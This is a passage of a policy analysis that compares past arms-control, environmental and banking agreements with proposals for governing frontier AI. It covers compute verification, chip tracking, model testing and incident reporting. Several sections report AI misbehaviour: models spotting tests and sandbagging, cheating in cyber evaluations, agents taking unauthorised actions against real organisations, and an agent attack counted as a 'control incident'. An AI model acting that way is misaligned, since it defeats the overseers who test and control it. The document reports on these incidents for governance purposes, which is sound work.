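The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is much stronger. Members declare their stocks and the factories that make the most relevant chemicals, and an organisation in The Hague sends inspectors to check. Members can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. Negotiators argued about this right for years. The United States had proposed it, but began to worry about its own secret sites when the Soviet Union accepted it in 1987, as Mikhail Gorbachev opened the country up.

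Britain helped find a compromise by running practice inspections at its own military bases. British officials learned how a host could cover sensitive equipment while still showing that it had no chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention includes rules for this "managed access". In 1992 Australia produced a complete compromise text that helped negotiators finish.

Chemical companies also supported the treaty. They didn't want the public to associate them with nerve gas, and they worked with negotiators on inspections they could accept. The treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined, so American manufacturers warned the Senate that they would lose exports if it rejected the treaty. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

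By July 2023 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes. This is probably the best result of any arms treaty, but the inspectors did not catch everything. Syria joined in 2013, hid part of its arsenal and used chemical weapons against its own people again. Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018.

The two treaties differed in more than their inspections. An army needs tonnes of nerve gas and a factory to make it, whereas a few grams of bacteria can multiply. The chemical treaty was also negotiated as the Cold War ended. Its success therefore doesn't prove that inspections would have worked for biological weapons in 1972. The biological treaty is still a strong warning against assuming that a great power will keep a promise nobody can check.

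### Treaties without the great powers

In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, surprised other governments by inviting them to return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a ban on anti-personnel landmines. The official UN talks worked by consensus and had produced only weak limits, so Canada, Norway and others negotiated separately, alongside an international campaign of charities and mine victims. At the final conference in Oslo, a two-thirds majority could outvote the remaining states.

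The United States took part in negotiating the Mine Ban Treaty and asked for an exception for Korea, where it relied on mines to slow any North Korean invasion. The other countries refused, and the United States didn't sign. Russia and China didn't sign either. Even so, 122 countries, including Britain, signed in December 1997, and members have since destroyed more than 55 million mines.

The treaty also had some influence on the United States, which never joined but said in 2014 that it would stop using these mines outside Korea. Trump reversed that policy in 2020. Russia has laid huge numbers of the mines in Ukraine since 2022. By February 2026 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had all left the treaty because they feared a Russian attack. They had been willing to give up their mines while Russia kept its own, but only as long as they felt safe.

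Supporters of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons hoped to repeat the success of the Ottawa landmine treaty. At the UN, 122 states voted for it and only the Netherlands voted against. None of the nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations, and Britain, the United States and France said they did not intend ever to join. More than 70 countries have ratified the treaty, but none of them has nuclear weapons. It may strengthen the moral case against the weapons, but it hasn't eliminated any warheads.

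Campaigners against landmines had an easier task than campaigners against nuclear weapons. Most armies could manage without mines, and over a hundred countries owned them, so a ban among willing states covered a large part of the problem. Only a few states have nuclear weapons, and all of them consider the weapons vital. Frontier AI looks much more like nuclear weapons, because two countries build nearly all of it.

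The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gives more hope because it made staying out expensive. Its members agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. They also banned imports of CFCs, and later of products containing them, from countries outside the treaty.

The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions put more pressure on countries outside the treaty as others joined. Suppose a country saves 3 units by staying out and using cheap CFCs, but loses 1 unit of trade for each large market inside the treaty. It does better outside if two large markets have joined, but better inside if four have. Once it joins, the next country would lose more trade by staying out. To get this process started, the treaty could take effect only when states responsible for two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it.

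The United States was one of the strongest supporters of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty limiting CFCs. American companies had already lost some of their CFC business when the country banned the chemicals in most spray cans, and DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits while it developed substitutes. The European Community resisted deep cuts at first, and Britain, home of the chemical company ICI, was among the most reluctant members. Margaret Thatcher later changed the British position and hosted a large conference in London in 1989. The following year, also in London, the treaty's members set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for replacing the chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

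Every UN member now belongs to the Montreal Protocol, and production of CFCs has almost ended. Outsiders can also check compliance without inspecting factories. In 2018 scientists reported that one CFC was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected, and they later traced much of the new pollution to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply.

A coalition on AI could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade rule and fund, but it would start without the largest producer. American companies also had a replacement for CFCs to sell, whereas nobody has an equally profitable substitute for a more capable model.

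### The cases compared

| Agreement | Main fears | Obstacle | What changed | Part of other countries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Soviet cheating; a lasting American monopoly | Inspection or disarmament first | Nothing important | Most backed Washington, without effect | No agreement |
| Test ban, 1963 | Secret tests; spying by inspectors; new nuclear powers | Three inspections a year or seven | Negotiators left out underground tests | Macmillan pressed for talks in Moscow | Much less fallout; testing moved underground |
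| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | More nuclear states, especially West Germany and China | NATO nuclear fleet; unequal burdens | Washington dropped the fleet and opened civilian plants | Ireland proposed it; others won promises in return | Nine nuclear states; no disarmament by the original five |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | A cheap weapon for poorer states | Link to chemical weapons | Nixon gave the weapons up; no inspections | Britain wrote the first draft | Huge secret Soviet programme |
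| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Hidden stocks; exposure of secret sites | Short-notice inspections | The Cold War ended; hosts could shield secrets | Britain tested inspections; Australia drafted a compromise | Declared stocks destroyed; some cheating |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | Loss of a useful defence | Consensus at the UN | Willing states negotiated separately | Canada and Norway led | Many mines destroyed; five members on Russia's border left |
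| Nuclear ban, 2017 | Loss of nuclear deterrence | Refusal of all nuclear states | Nothing among those states | Non-nuclear states wrote it | No warheads removed |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Skin cancer; loss of business to competitors | Cost; European reluctance | Substitutes, trade rules and, later, a fund | Poorer states bargained for money and time | CFC production almost ended |

With one exception, the superpowers accepted limits on their own weapons only when both sides considered the weapons dispensable or could verify compliance to their satisfaction. The exception was the ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union broke because its leaders still wanted the weapons and nobody could carry out inspections. Eight cases can't establish a rule, especially as most of them come from one rivalry, but they give little reason to hope that Washington and Beijing will accept an unverified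 limit on technology they both consider vital.

Middle powers contributed most when they worked on a specific problem. The great powers could use Britain's practice inspections and Australia's compromise text, while the countries that backed the nuclear ban, though a majority, could only express disapproval. AISI's work on technical standards resembles the British and Australian examples more than Burnham's speeches do.

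### Where the nuclear comparison misleads

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found many objections to the comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while businesses and public services use AI for many purposes. AI is software, which is hard to detect. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades. AI also changes very quickly, and experts disagree much more about its dangers.

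Governments in 1946 had seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima, but AI has produced nothing comparable. The July attack on Hugging Face alarmed specialists but caused no physical destruction for the public to see. A leader today has better grounds for doubting the danger of AI than a leader in 1963 had for doubting the danger of nuclear war.

Zaidi and Dafoe also argue that nuclear weapons differ from AI because a country that can retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little security from more bombs, so it can accept limits. Nobody has identified a point at which further advances in AI would add similarly little. A government may always expect the next model to make its companies richer and its armed forces stronger. This seriously weakens comparisons with the nuclear treaties of the 1960s and 1970s, whose signatories could stop at a level they considered sufficient.

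AI's rapid progress is another reason not to copy the nuclear treaties. Negotiations on the test ban lasted from October 1958 to August 1963. A negotiation of that length ending today would have started before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Any list of dangerous capabilities would be out of date before the parties ratified it.

The Montreal Protocol has a partial solution to this. A two-thirds vote of its members can tighten the cuts on chemicals already listed, and the change binds every member without a new round of ratification. Governments could revise a threshold for training compute in the same way. But the United States and China are each unlikely to let other countries outvote them on AI. Both would probably demand a veto, which would slow revisions.

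Private companies are less of an obstacle than the nuclear comparison suggests. Chemical manufacturers helped design inspections of their own factories, and DuPont eventually supported limits on CFCs, one of its products. But nerve gas was not an important business for the chemical industry, and CFCs were a small part of DuPont's. Frontier models are almost the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, so a strict limit would cost them far more.

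The hardest difference to deal with is that AI models are easy to copy. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable disk. Inspectors can watch a country dismantle a bomb and measure the plutonium that comes out, but if a company deletes a model in front of them, they can't know whether it kept another copy.

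Biological weapons are a better comparison for frontier AI, because a laboratory can regrow a whole stock from one hidden vial, much as a developer can make new copies of a model from one hidden copy. This suggests that governments should concentrate on controlling what developers build next, since they could never be sure they had removed every copy of an existing model.

The strongest point in favour of the nuclear comparison is that AI developers depend on advanced chips as bomb-makers depend on enriched uranium or plutonium. A government could record each chip's serial number and owner from the factory onwards. Hatz reports that researchers who favour this approach acknowledge its limits. Chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones are harder to find than nuclear material. Once somebody has released or stolen a model's weights, others can run it on far fewer chips than its developer needed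 to train it.

These differences explain why most of the works that discuss an "IAEA for AI" express serious doubts about it. Stubb, the Finnish president, would like such a body, but the IAEA gained the right to look for undeclared plants only after 40 years and a scandal in Iraq. Several researchers would instead combine functions from different institutions, such as scientific assessment from the UN's climate panel and safety standards from civil aviation.

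Hatz still defends the comparison, arguing that the differences are informative too. It is useful to know if a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, and scholars can learn as much from failed nuclear policies as from successful ones. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, has studied how Soviet spies obtained secrets from the wartime bomb project despite its strict security. He concludes that AI developers can't count on secrecy to preserve a lead long enough to make a powerful system safe.

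Nuclear history is worth studying, but that doesn't make a nuclear treaty a suitable model for AI. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* concludes from the Baruch Plan that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit. This is true, but the order of steps mattered at least as much, and negotiators can change the order. For example, they could have both sides declare their largest data centres on the same day, without their companies handing over any models or training methods.

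## Whether compliance could be checked

If the United States and China declared their largest data centres, each would want to know whether the other's list was complete and what the listed chips were doing. The chips' use is much harder to see from outside. Researchers have worked out in some detail how to check both, but engineers have yet to build much of the equipment. Checking compliance with Burnham's principles would require other kinds of evidence, most of it inside the companies.

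### What an outsider would have to see

An inspector enforcing a limit on training compute has to establish how many operations went into each declared model, and that nobody trained an undeclared one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, split this kind of task into four checks:

- The developer produced its declared models in the way it claims.
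- Those models have the properties that the agreement requires, such as a low score on a test of weapons knowledge.
- The data centres that everyone knows about did no other large-scale work.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large collection of chips scattered over many places.

Checking compliance with Burnham's principle of human control would require the inspector to have more access to the company. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines "monitorability" as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. To judge it, an inspector could read the logs of a company's monitoring system, stage misbehaviour to see whether the system raises an alert, and test the mechanism for stopping the model.

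By July 2026 one of AISI's teams was stress-testing the internal monitors of frontier companies. But AISI warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. Staged tests can show that a monitor is inadequate, but a monitor that passes may still miss a kind of misbehaviour that nobody thought to stage.

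To check transparency, an outsider has to look for reports that a company should have made but didn't. Independent verification is the easiest of these principles to check, because the experts can say publicly whether a company gave them access and what it withheld.

All of these checks come close to the secrets that make governments wary of inspections. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a scheme that works for road traffic statistics may be useless for a secret like the Coca-Cola formula, and the code and data behind a frontier model are much more like the formula.

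### Following the chips

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed an early and detailed scheme for monitoring training runs. The largest runs need thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. The countries that make these chips would track each one through the supply chain so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of the chips in a data centre.

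Inspectors need to check only a fairly small sample of chips. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and has used 10,000 of them in a forbidden run. Each chip the inspectors pick has a 10% chance of having been used in that run, so checking 44 gives them a 99% chance of finding at least one that was. Checking six would be enough to exceed the detection threshold of 3/7 in the earlier example of a race. If the run used only 1,000 chips, the inspectors would need to check about 460 for the same 99% chance. These figures assume that every chip is on the register and that its records accurately show what it did.

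To address the second problem, Shavit proposes building software into the chip that would occasionally save a copy of whatever part of a model was in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. At an inspection, the developer would hand over a "hash" of the transcript, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the transcript.

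The inspectors and the developer would then check together, under secure conditions, that the training described in the transcript produces the saved copies. If it does, the inspectors know how much compute the run used and can confirm agreed facts about the data without taking the model away. If a saved copy matches no declared run, they have evidence of an undeclared one.

Shavit presents this as a high-level design with open problems. For example, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, many of which lack the necessary security features. Governments may not be able to convert these chips or even find them.

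### Finding and measuring data centres

A large data centre is easy to detect. An advanced AI chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts. A site with 100,000 chips therefore needs about 140 megawatts, enough for well over 100,000 homes, and its substations and cooling equipment are visible in satellite photographs. A site with 10,000 chips needs about 14 megawatts and could be mistaken for an ordinary data centre or a factory.

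Photographs and electricity bills do not show what the chips are computing. Shavit notes that a beneficial model and a criminal one need the same hardware. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to six stronger methods, three technical and three that rely on people.

One of the three technical methods uses security features in the chip, as in Shavit's scheme. The other two use separate devices, which helps when one side doesn't trust the chipmaker. One of these is a network tap, which both sides would examine beforehand. It copies the data passing between chips and checks it against the work the developer declared.

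The third method uses sensors such as power meters to account for all of a site's computing. For example, 100,000 chips can perform about 10²⁶ useful operations in a month. If a developer declares only 6 × 10²⁵, the chips should have been idle for about 40% of the time, and the power readings should show whether they were. Inspectors would also check the declaration by repeating a sample of the declared work on a small computing cluster that both sides trusted.

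These methods are at different stages of development. Some on-chip security features are already common because they protect customers against ordinary hackers, but using them to prove to a rival government what a chip has computed raises unsolved problems. Engineers could fit taps and sensors to existing chips, although the strongest taps need redesigned hardware. Power meters exist, but engineers still lack a reliable way to calculate how much power a given piece of AI work should use, and tamper-proof enclosures for the servers.

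Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around all three technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Their summary lists the remaining work but includes no estimate of how many years it would take. The on-chip method would probably take longest, because manufacturers would have to put new designs into production and data centres would have to replace old chips.

### How a fixed limit loses its force

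Even with perfect records, inspectors would learn only how much computing power was used to build a model. Governments care more about what the model can do, and developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing power.

Take a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP. A current chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 10,000 of them perform 4 × 10¹⁸ and reach the ceiling in 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days. With 100,000 chips it takes about 29 days. Now suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and the chips stay the same:

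| Years from now | Compute for the same capability (FLOP) | Time with 10,000 chips | Time with 100,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 289 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 289 days | 29 days | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 96 days | 10 days | 3,300 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 32 days | 3 days | 1,100 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 4 days | 9 hours | 120 |

After two years, a developer could use a ninth of the permitted compute to build the model that the ceiling was meant to prevent. With the full 10²⁶ FLOP, it could build a model that would take 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP today.

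Governments could keep lowering the ceiling, as the technical body in MIRI's draft treaty could, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller clusters. Shavit acknowledges that inspectors can't reliably detect runs below a certain size, because nobody monitors old and non-specialised chips. A falling ceiling would eventually reach that size, though it would take longer if algorithms improved more slowly. If they improved by a factor of two a year, the figure in the last row would be 625 chips instead of 120.

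MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is a hundred times lower than the one in the example, and 10,000 chips would reach it in under three days. Baker and colleagues studied the use of thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for two months would use about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times MIRI's limit. MIRI's proposal, the strictest, would therefore need finer monitoring than the Baker study covers.

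A ceiling on the computing used in training also misses some of what makes a model capable, because a developer can let a finished model work longer on each problem. The AI Security Institute found that AI agents could solve harder tasks when testers allowed them more computing. Developers may also spread training over many sites, so inspectors would have to add up the computing at all of them to tell whether a run had exceeded the ceiling.

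Inspecting data centres cannot control the spread of openly released weights, because anyone can copy them. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A limit that covered the leading companies but not the developers of open models might therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only months.

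### Employees, interviews and spies

The three methods that rely on people are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use. Employees could report violations privately, under rules that limit what they could disclose. Governments would have to protect and perhaps reward them.

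How likely whistleblowers are to expose a violation depends on how many people know about it and how willing each is to report it. If 200 employees know, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If only 20 know, it falls to 18%. It is also 18% if 200 know but each has only a 0.1% chance of reporting it, perhaps because the state punishes informers harshly.

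For that reason, whistleblowers would probably do little to ease American fears of secret Chinese breaches. Automation could make whistleblowing less effective in both countries, because fewer people would know enough to report anything if AI systems did most of the work on their successors. AISI worries most about this kind of automation.

Interviewers might catch a violation by noticing inconsistent answers. Better lie detectors could help, but a government could easily abuse them. Intelligence agencies can start work without an agreement, but a government that learns of a violation from a spy may be unable to show its evidence to others.

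Using several methods together should make violations easier to detect. If each of the six methods had an independent 30% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be 88%. For the three methods that rely on people, it would be 66%. In a closed country, though, those three would probably be weak for the same reasons, so their combined chance would be lower than 66%.

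### What the institutes can test today

Most model tests serve the second of the four checks, which is whether a model has the properties the rules require. AISI tests what models can do in cybersecurity, chemistry, biology and software engineering, and how easily users can get past their safeguards, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. For the hardest cyber tests, AISI builds simulated company networks and lets a model attack them.

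In results AISI published in May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six attempts out of ten. It also became the first model to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three attempts out of ten. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) adds that the strongest models succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in a separate set. When models succeed that often, testers can't tell how much further their abilities extend. AISI cautions that its results don't show how models would perform against defended company systems.

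Models can distort the results too. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), some models can now distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A model that carries out a dangerous task in a test is clearly capable of it, but one that fails may have deliberately underperformed or been prompted badly. Tests are therefore better at finding a violation than at proving compliance.

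Testing can be dangerous. During one of the AI Security Institute's own cyber evaluations, agents with internet access took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and began to monitor its evaluations in real time. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute could resume most of the paused tests by 1 October. Any international inspectorate that tested frontier models would need the same precautions.

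AISI does all this without legal powers over developers. It is a directorate of a government department and neither approves nor bans models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* explains. Voluntary agreements give it access to models before release. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that it was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology must be realistic about how permanent such access is, and the US government has already shown that it can interfere.

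The American testing centre also works mostly by agreement with companies, and the White House accord is voluntary. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* says the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks its promises, because they are public.

The European Commission has firmer powers under the AI Act. It can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and fine a company that refuses. China's security assessments are compulsory too, but only for services open to the public. None of these arrangements lets one country's officials test a model that a company in another country uses only internally.

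### Incident reports

Burnham has not defined an incident, but three American agencies have. On 16 October 2026 the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the country's cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* quotes their definition of a "control incident", in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's controls. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly meet this definition. A "near-miss" is an event that didn't become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

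The definition doesn't cover cases in which an outsider tricked an agent into misbehaving, because the agencies treat those actions as instructed. Companies would need a separate rule for these cases. The definition is still detailed enough to be a starting point for a G20 standard, and the United States would find it hard to object because the wording is its own.

American agencies ask companies to share details of control incidents voluntarily with NIST and the National Security Agency, and with the public where appropriate (The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). Britain and other countries might never see the confidential reports.

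An outsider also has to work out why a company has reported no incidents. The company may be very careful, have poor monitors or be hiding something. An auditor could randomly sample alarms from its monitoring system, decide which met the definition, and check whether the company had reported them. Reports from victims, such as Hugging Face, would be a further check on incidents that affected people or organisations outside the company.

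Automated research inside companies is harder to see because it can worry other governments even when it goes as planned. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no systematic reporting on how much research the frontier companies automate, how much computing they give to AI-directed experiments, or how much of their progress comes from AI-generated ideas. Power meters can't measure any of this, since an experiment uses the same electricity whether a person or an AI designed it. Companies would have to report the figures, and auditors would need access to research records to check them.

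### The missing standard for evaluations

There is no joint standard for testing frontier models. The closest equivalent comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, known until December 2025 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The network, which Britain coordinates in 2026, does not include China.

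In July 2026 the network completed its first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026). It is for independent evaluators who run existing automated tests, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. It advises them to decide in advance what a test should measure, check that the test is neither too easy nor too hard, and compare a sample of the automatic grades with human judgements.

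The guidance does not cover the tests that matter most for Burnham's principles. NAAIMES left out tests of AI agents, of safeguards, of a model's tendency to behave in certain ways, and of how much a model helps a person carry out a dangerous task. It also left out how to interpret the results. An agreement that banned models above some level of danger would need common rules on all of these.

Compliance could be difficult to check. Under the guidance, evaluators should always grade answers in the same way, but they may need to prompt different models differently to get the best performance from each. Two institutes could therefore follow the guidance, test the same model and disagree about whether it crosses a threshold because one had worked harder to bring out its abilities. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have already complained about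 differences between British and American tests.

The members have some experience of working together. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a joint exercise led by Britain, Singapore and Japan in 2025 that tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. In 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. The network plans to give particular attention to agents in its next guidance, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

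Cooperation has political limits even among these members. In February, NIST (2026) announced that the American institute would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement. AISI is also cautious. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026) says that AISI does not wish to "mandate requirements" and hopes to develop practices with industry that could later inform formal standards. AISI's directors told Burnham in November that their first drafts would be voluntary and would cover monitoring, transparency about automated research, and risk management.

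### Whether dangerous models will keep needing huge data centres

Baker and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that governments could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with confidence. They found a plausible way to deal with every practical difficulty they identified, including attempts by a state to cheat. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues analysed several possible agreements, using pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics to avoid wishful thinking.

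Sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could enforce limits on powerful models. They could be right even if power meters and network taps work. If a dangerous model soon needs only a few hundred chips, inspectors could account for every large data centre in the world and still miss it.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether the most dangerous models will keep needing very large numbers of chips. Shavit admitted that his scheme depends on this and that machine-learning researchers disagree about it. The sceptics are probably right that any fixed level of capability will need fewer chips over time, as the compute example shows. The optimists have a better case at the frontier, since the leading companies still buy as many chips as they can and would be unlikely to do so if size no longer helped. Inspectors could plausibly watch the few companies that reach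 each new level first, which would give other countries some time to prepare before the same ability became cheap.

Governments can test the equipment before they settle this dispute. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes, some with institutes such as AISI, in which experts attack the devices to find their weaknesses. Britain could host one in a British data centre and invite American and Chinese engineers to try to break the same power sensor.

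## Whether non-binding principles change conduct

Governments can agree on principles long before engineers finish a tamper-proof power sensor. As evidence that this is worth doing, Burnham told the General Assembly that after the 2008 financial crisis the G20 countries agreed principles for banks and each applied them at home, "and it worked". Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, built much of his legacy on that response, according to enikos.gr. Burnham's claim holds up well for the first few years after the crisis but rather badly after that.

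### From Washington to Basel

Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, collapsed in September 2008. Two months later George W. Bush hosted the first summit of G20 leaders in Washington. Their *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008) set out five principles: transparency and accountability, sound regulation, integrity in financial markets, international cooperation, and reform of bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. The leaders also agreed that regulation was "first and foremost the responsibility of national regulators" and warned against too much of it. Kratsios could probably accept both points today.

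The G20 leaders gave their finance ministers an action plan, with the most urgent items due by 31 March 2009, and promised to meet again by the end of April. Guebert's *The G20 Washington Summit Commitments* counted 95 commitments. *Assessing the G-20 Declaration*, published by Foreign Policy In Focus, criticised almost all the action items as too general to measure. Clement-Jones and others have made a similar complaint about Burnham's four principles.

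But the details followed quickly. In London on 2 April 2009, the leaders published a progress report on each of the 47 actions in the Washington plan. They also turned a smaller forum of financial officials into the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally. According to the G20's *Declaration on Strengthening the Financial System* (2009), the FSB's members agreed to implement international standards and to undergo regular peer reviews by officials from other countries. In Pittsburgh that September, the G20 (2009) set itself "strict and precise timetables".

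The FSB cannot force a country to do anything. Nor can the Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes international rules for banks. Lawyers call such rules soft law. The rules gain legal force only when a country writes them into its own law. The country's regulator can then fine a bank that breaks them or take away the bank's licence.

The best-known rules, Basel III, require banks to fund more of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer. Supervisors measure a bank's capital against its total assets, weighted by risk. Under the old rules, a bank with weighted assets of 100 could have as little as 2 in ordinary share capital, so a loss of 3 would have wiped out its shareholders. Basel III raised the normal requirement to 7, which would leave the same bank with 4 after that loss.

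The Basel Committee finished the package in 2017, partly to deal with banks that calculate the risk weights using their own models. If the standard method gives weighted assets of 100 and the bank's model gives 50, the new "output floor" requires the bank to use at least 72.5. At a 7% capital ratio, it then needs about 5.1 of capital instead of 3.5. Bank supervisors had long experience of self-assessment and still decided that it needed an outside limit. Frontier AI developers also judge the dangers of their own models.

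### How much of it countries carried out

Countries adopted many of the original 2010 Basel III rules, though often well after the deadline. Large international banks raised their ordinary share capital from about 7% of risk-weighted assets in 2011 to about 13% a decade later. The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) credits the reforms with helping to prevent a more severe crisis in 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed and the Swiss government arranged a rescue of Credit Suisse. The FSB is hardly a neutral judge, but the increase in capital is not in doubt. Countries have also largely completed the reforms of derivatives trading.

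Members have been much slower to implement the 2017 rules, which were due to take effect in January 2023. By the end of September 2026, according to the Basel Committee, three quarters of its members had published all the rules, but only 47% had put all of them into force. About 85% were applying the output floor and the revised rules on credit risk, and a little over 40% were applying the rules on trading losses. The Committee expects members to be nearly finished in the first half of 2027, almost 20 years after work on Basel III began.

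The United States caused some of the delay. In July 2023 American regulators proposed rules that would have raised capital requirements for large banks by about 16%. The banks lobbied hard against them, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision outlined a weaker version, with an increase of about 9% for the largest banks. The regulators finalized neither version. They issued new proposals in March 2026, with adjustments specific to the United States, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*.

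Other governments then hesitated too. Britain postponed its own rules, now due in January 2027, because it did not know when the United States would act, according to ORX's *Prudential Regulation Authority confirms final Basel 3.1 rules*. The European Union applied most of the package in 2025, but it is phasing in the output floor until 2032, four years later than first planned, according to KPMG's *Basel 3.1*. It also delayed the rules on trading losses. No government wanted its banks to bear costs that American banks avoided. Companies racing to release frontier models would object much more strongly to costs that their foreign competitors avoided.

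The United States also relaxed some earlier rules for medium-sized banks in 2019. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve's own review partly blamed that decision. Randal Quarles, who led the Federal Reserve's supervision in 2019, disputed this. He later chaired the FSB's review of why countries were so slow to keep their promises.

Peer review had some effect. In 2014 the Basel Committee's reviewers embarrassed the European Union by publicly grading its capital rules "materially non-compliant". Several countries corrected their rules during their reviews. But the Committee could not punish anyone, and the European Union kept some of the exceptions the reviewers had criticised.

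The reviews are also slow. The Committee plans to publish its assessment of how the European Union and the United States apply the revised risk weights in the second quarter of 2029, and of how China does so at the end of that year. Reviews of frontier AI would have to be much faster. Gaps also persist in emergency funding for failing banks. A separate FSB peer review found that fewer than half of jurisdictions had funding that was clearly defined, large enough and quick to deploy, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog urges authorities to close gaps in emergency funding*.

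In its October 2026 conclusions, Quarles's team blamed the delays mainly on differences in national law, markets and political capacity, according to Portfolio's *Figyelmeztetést adtak ki a mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2026), a Hungarian summary of a Reuters report. For emerging risks, the team advised the FSB to start with high-level principles and add detailed requirements as it understood the risk better, which is also Burnham's sequence.

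But the team's first report found that countries had generally implemented the earliest reforms best, possibly because the crisis was still fresh. A government that agrees on principles now and leaves the details for later may find that interest has faded by then. The principles of 2008 did little by themselves. Banks changed because the Basel Committee turned some of those principles into numerical standards, which national regulators made compulsory.

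### Which of the conditions hold for AI

The G20 leaders met in London during what the US Treasury's summary of the summit, *Strengthening the Financial System and Restoring Global Growth*, described as the worst economic and financial crisis since the Second World War. Voters had already lost jobs and homes, and governments had spent enormous sums rescuing banks. The attacks on Hugging Face and the DWP were serious, but most people in G20 countries never noticed them.

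The Straits Times reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. A disaster of that kind might lead governments to an agreement within months, as Lehman Brothers' collapse did, and they would then probably adopt whatever draft was ready.

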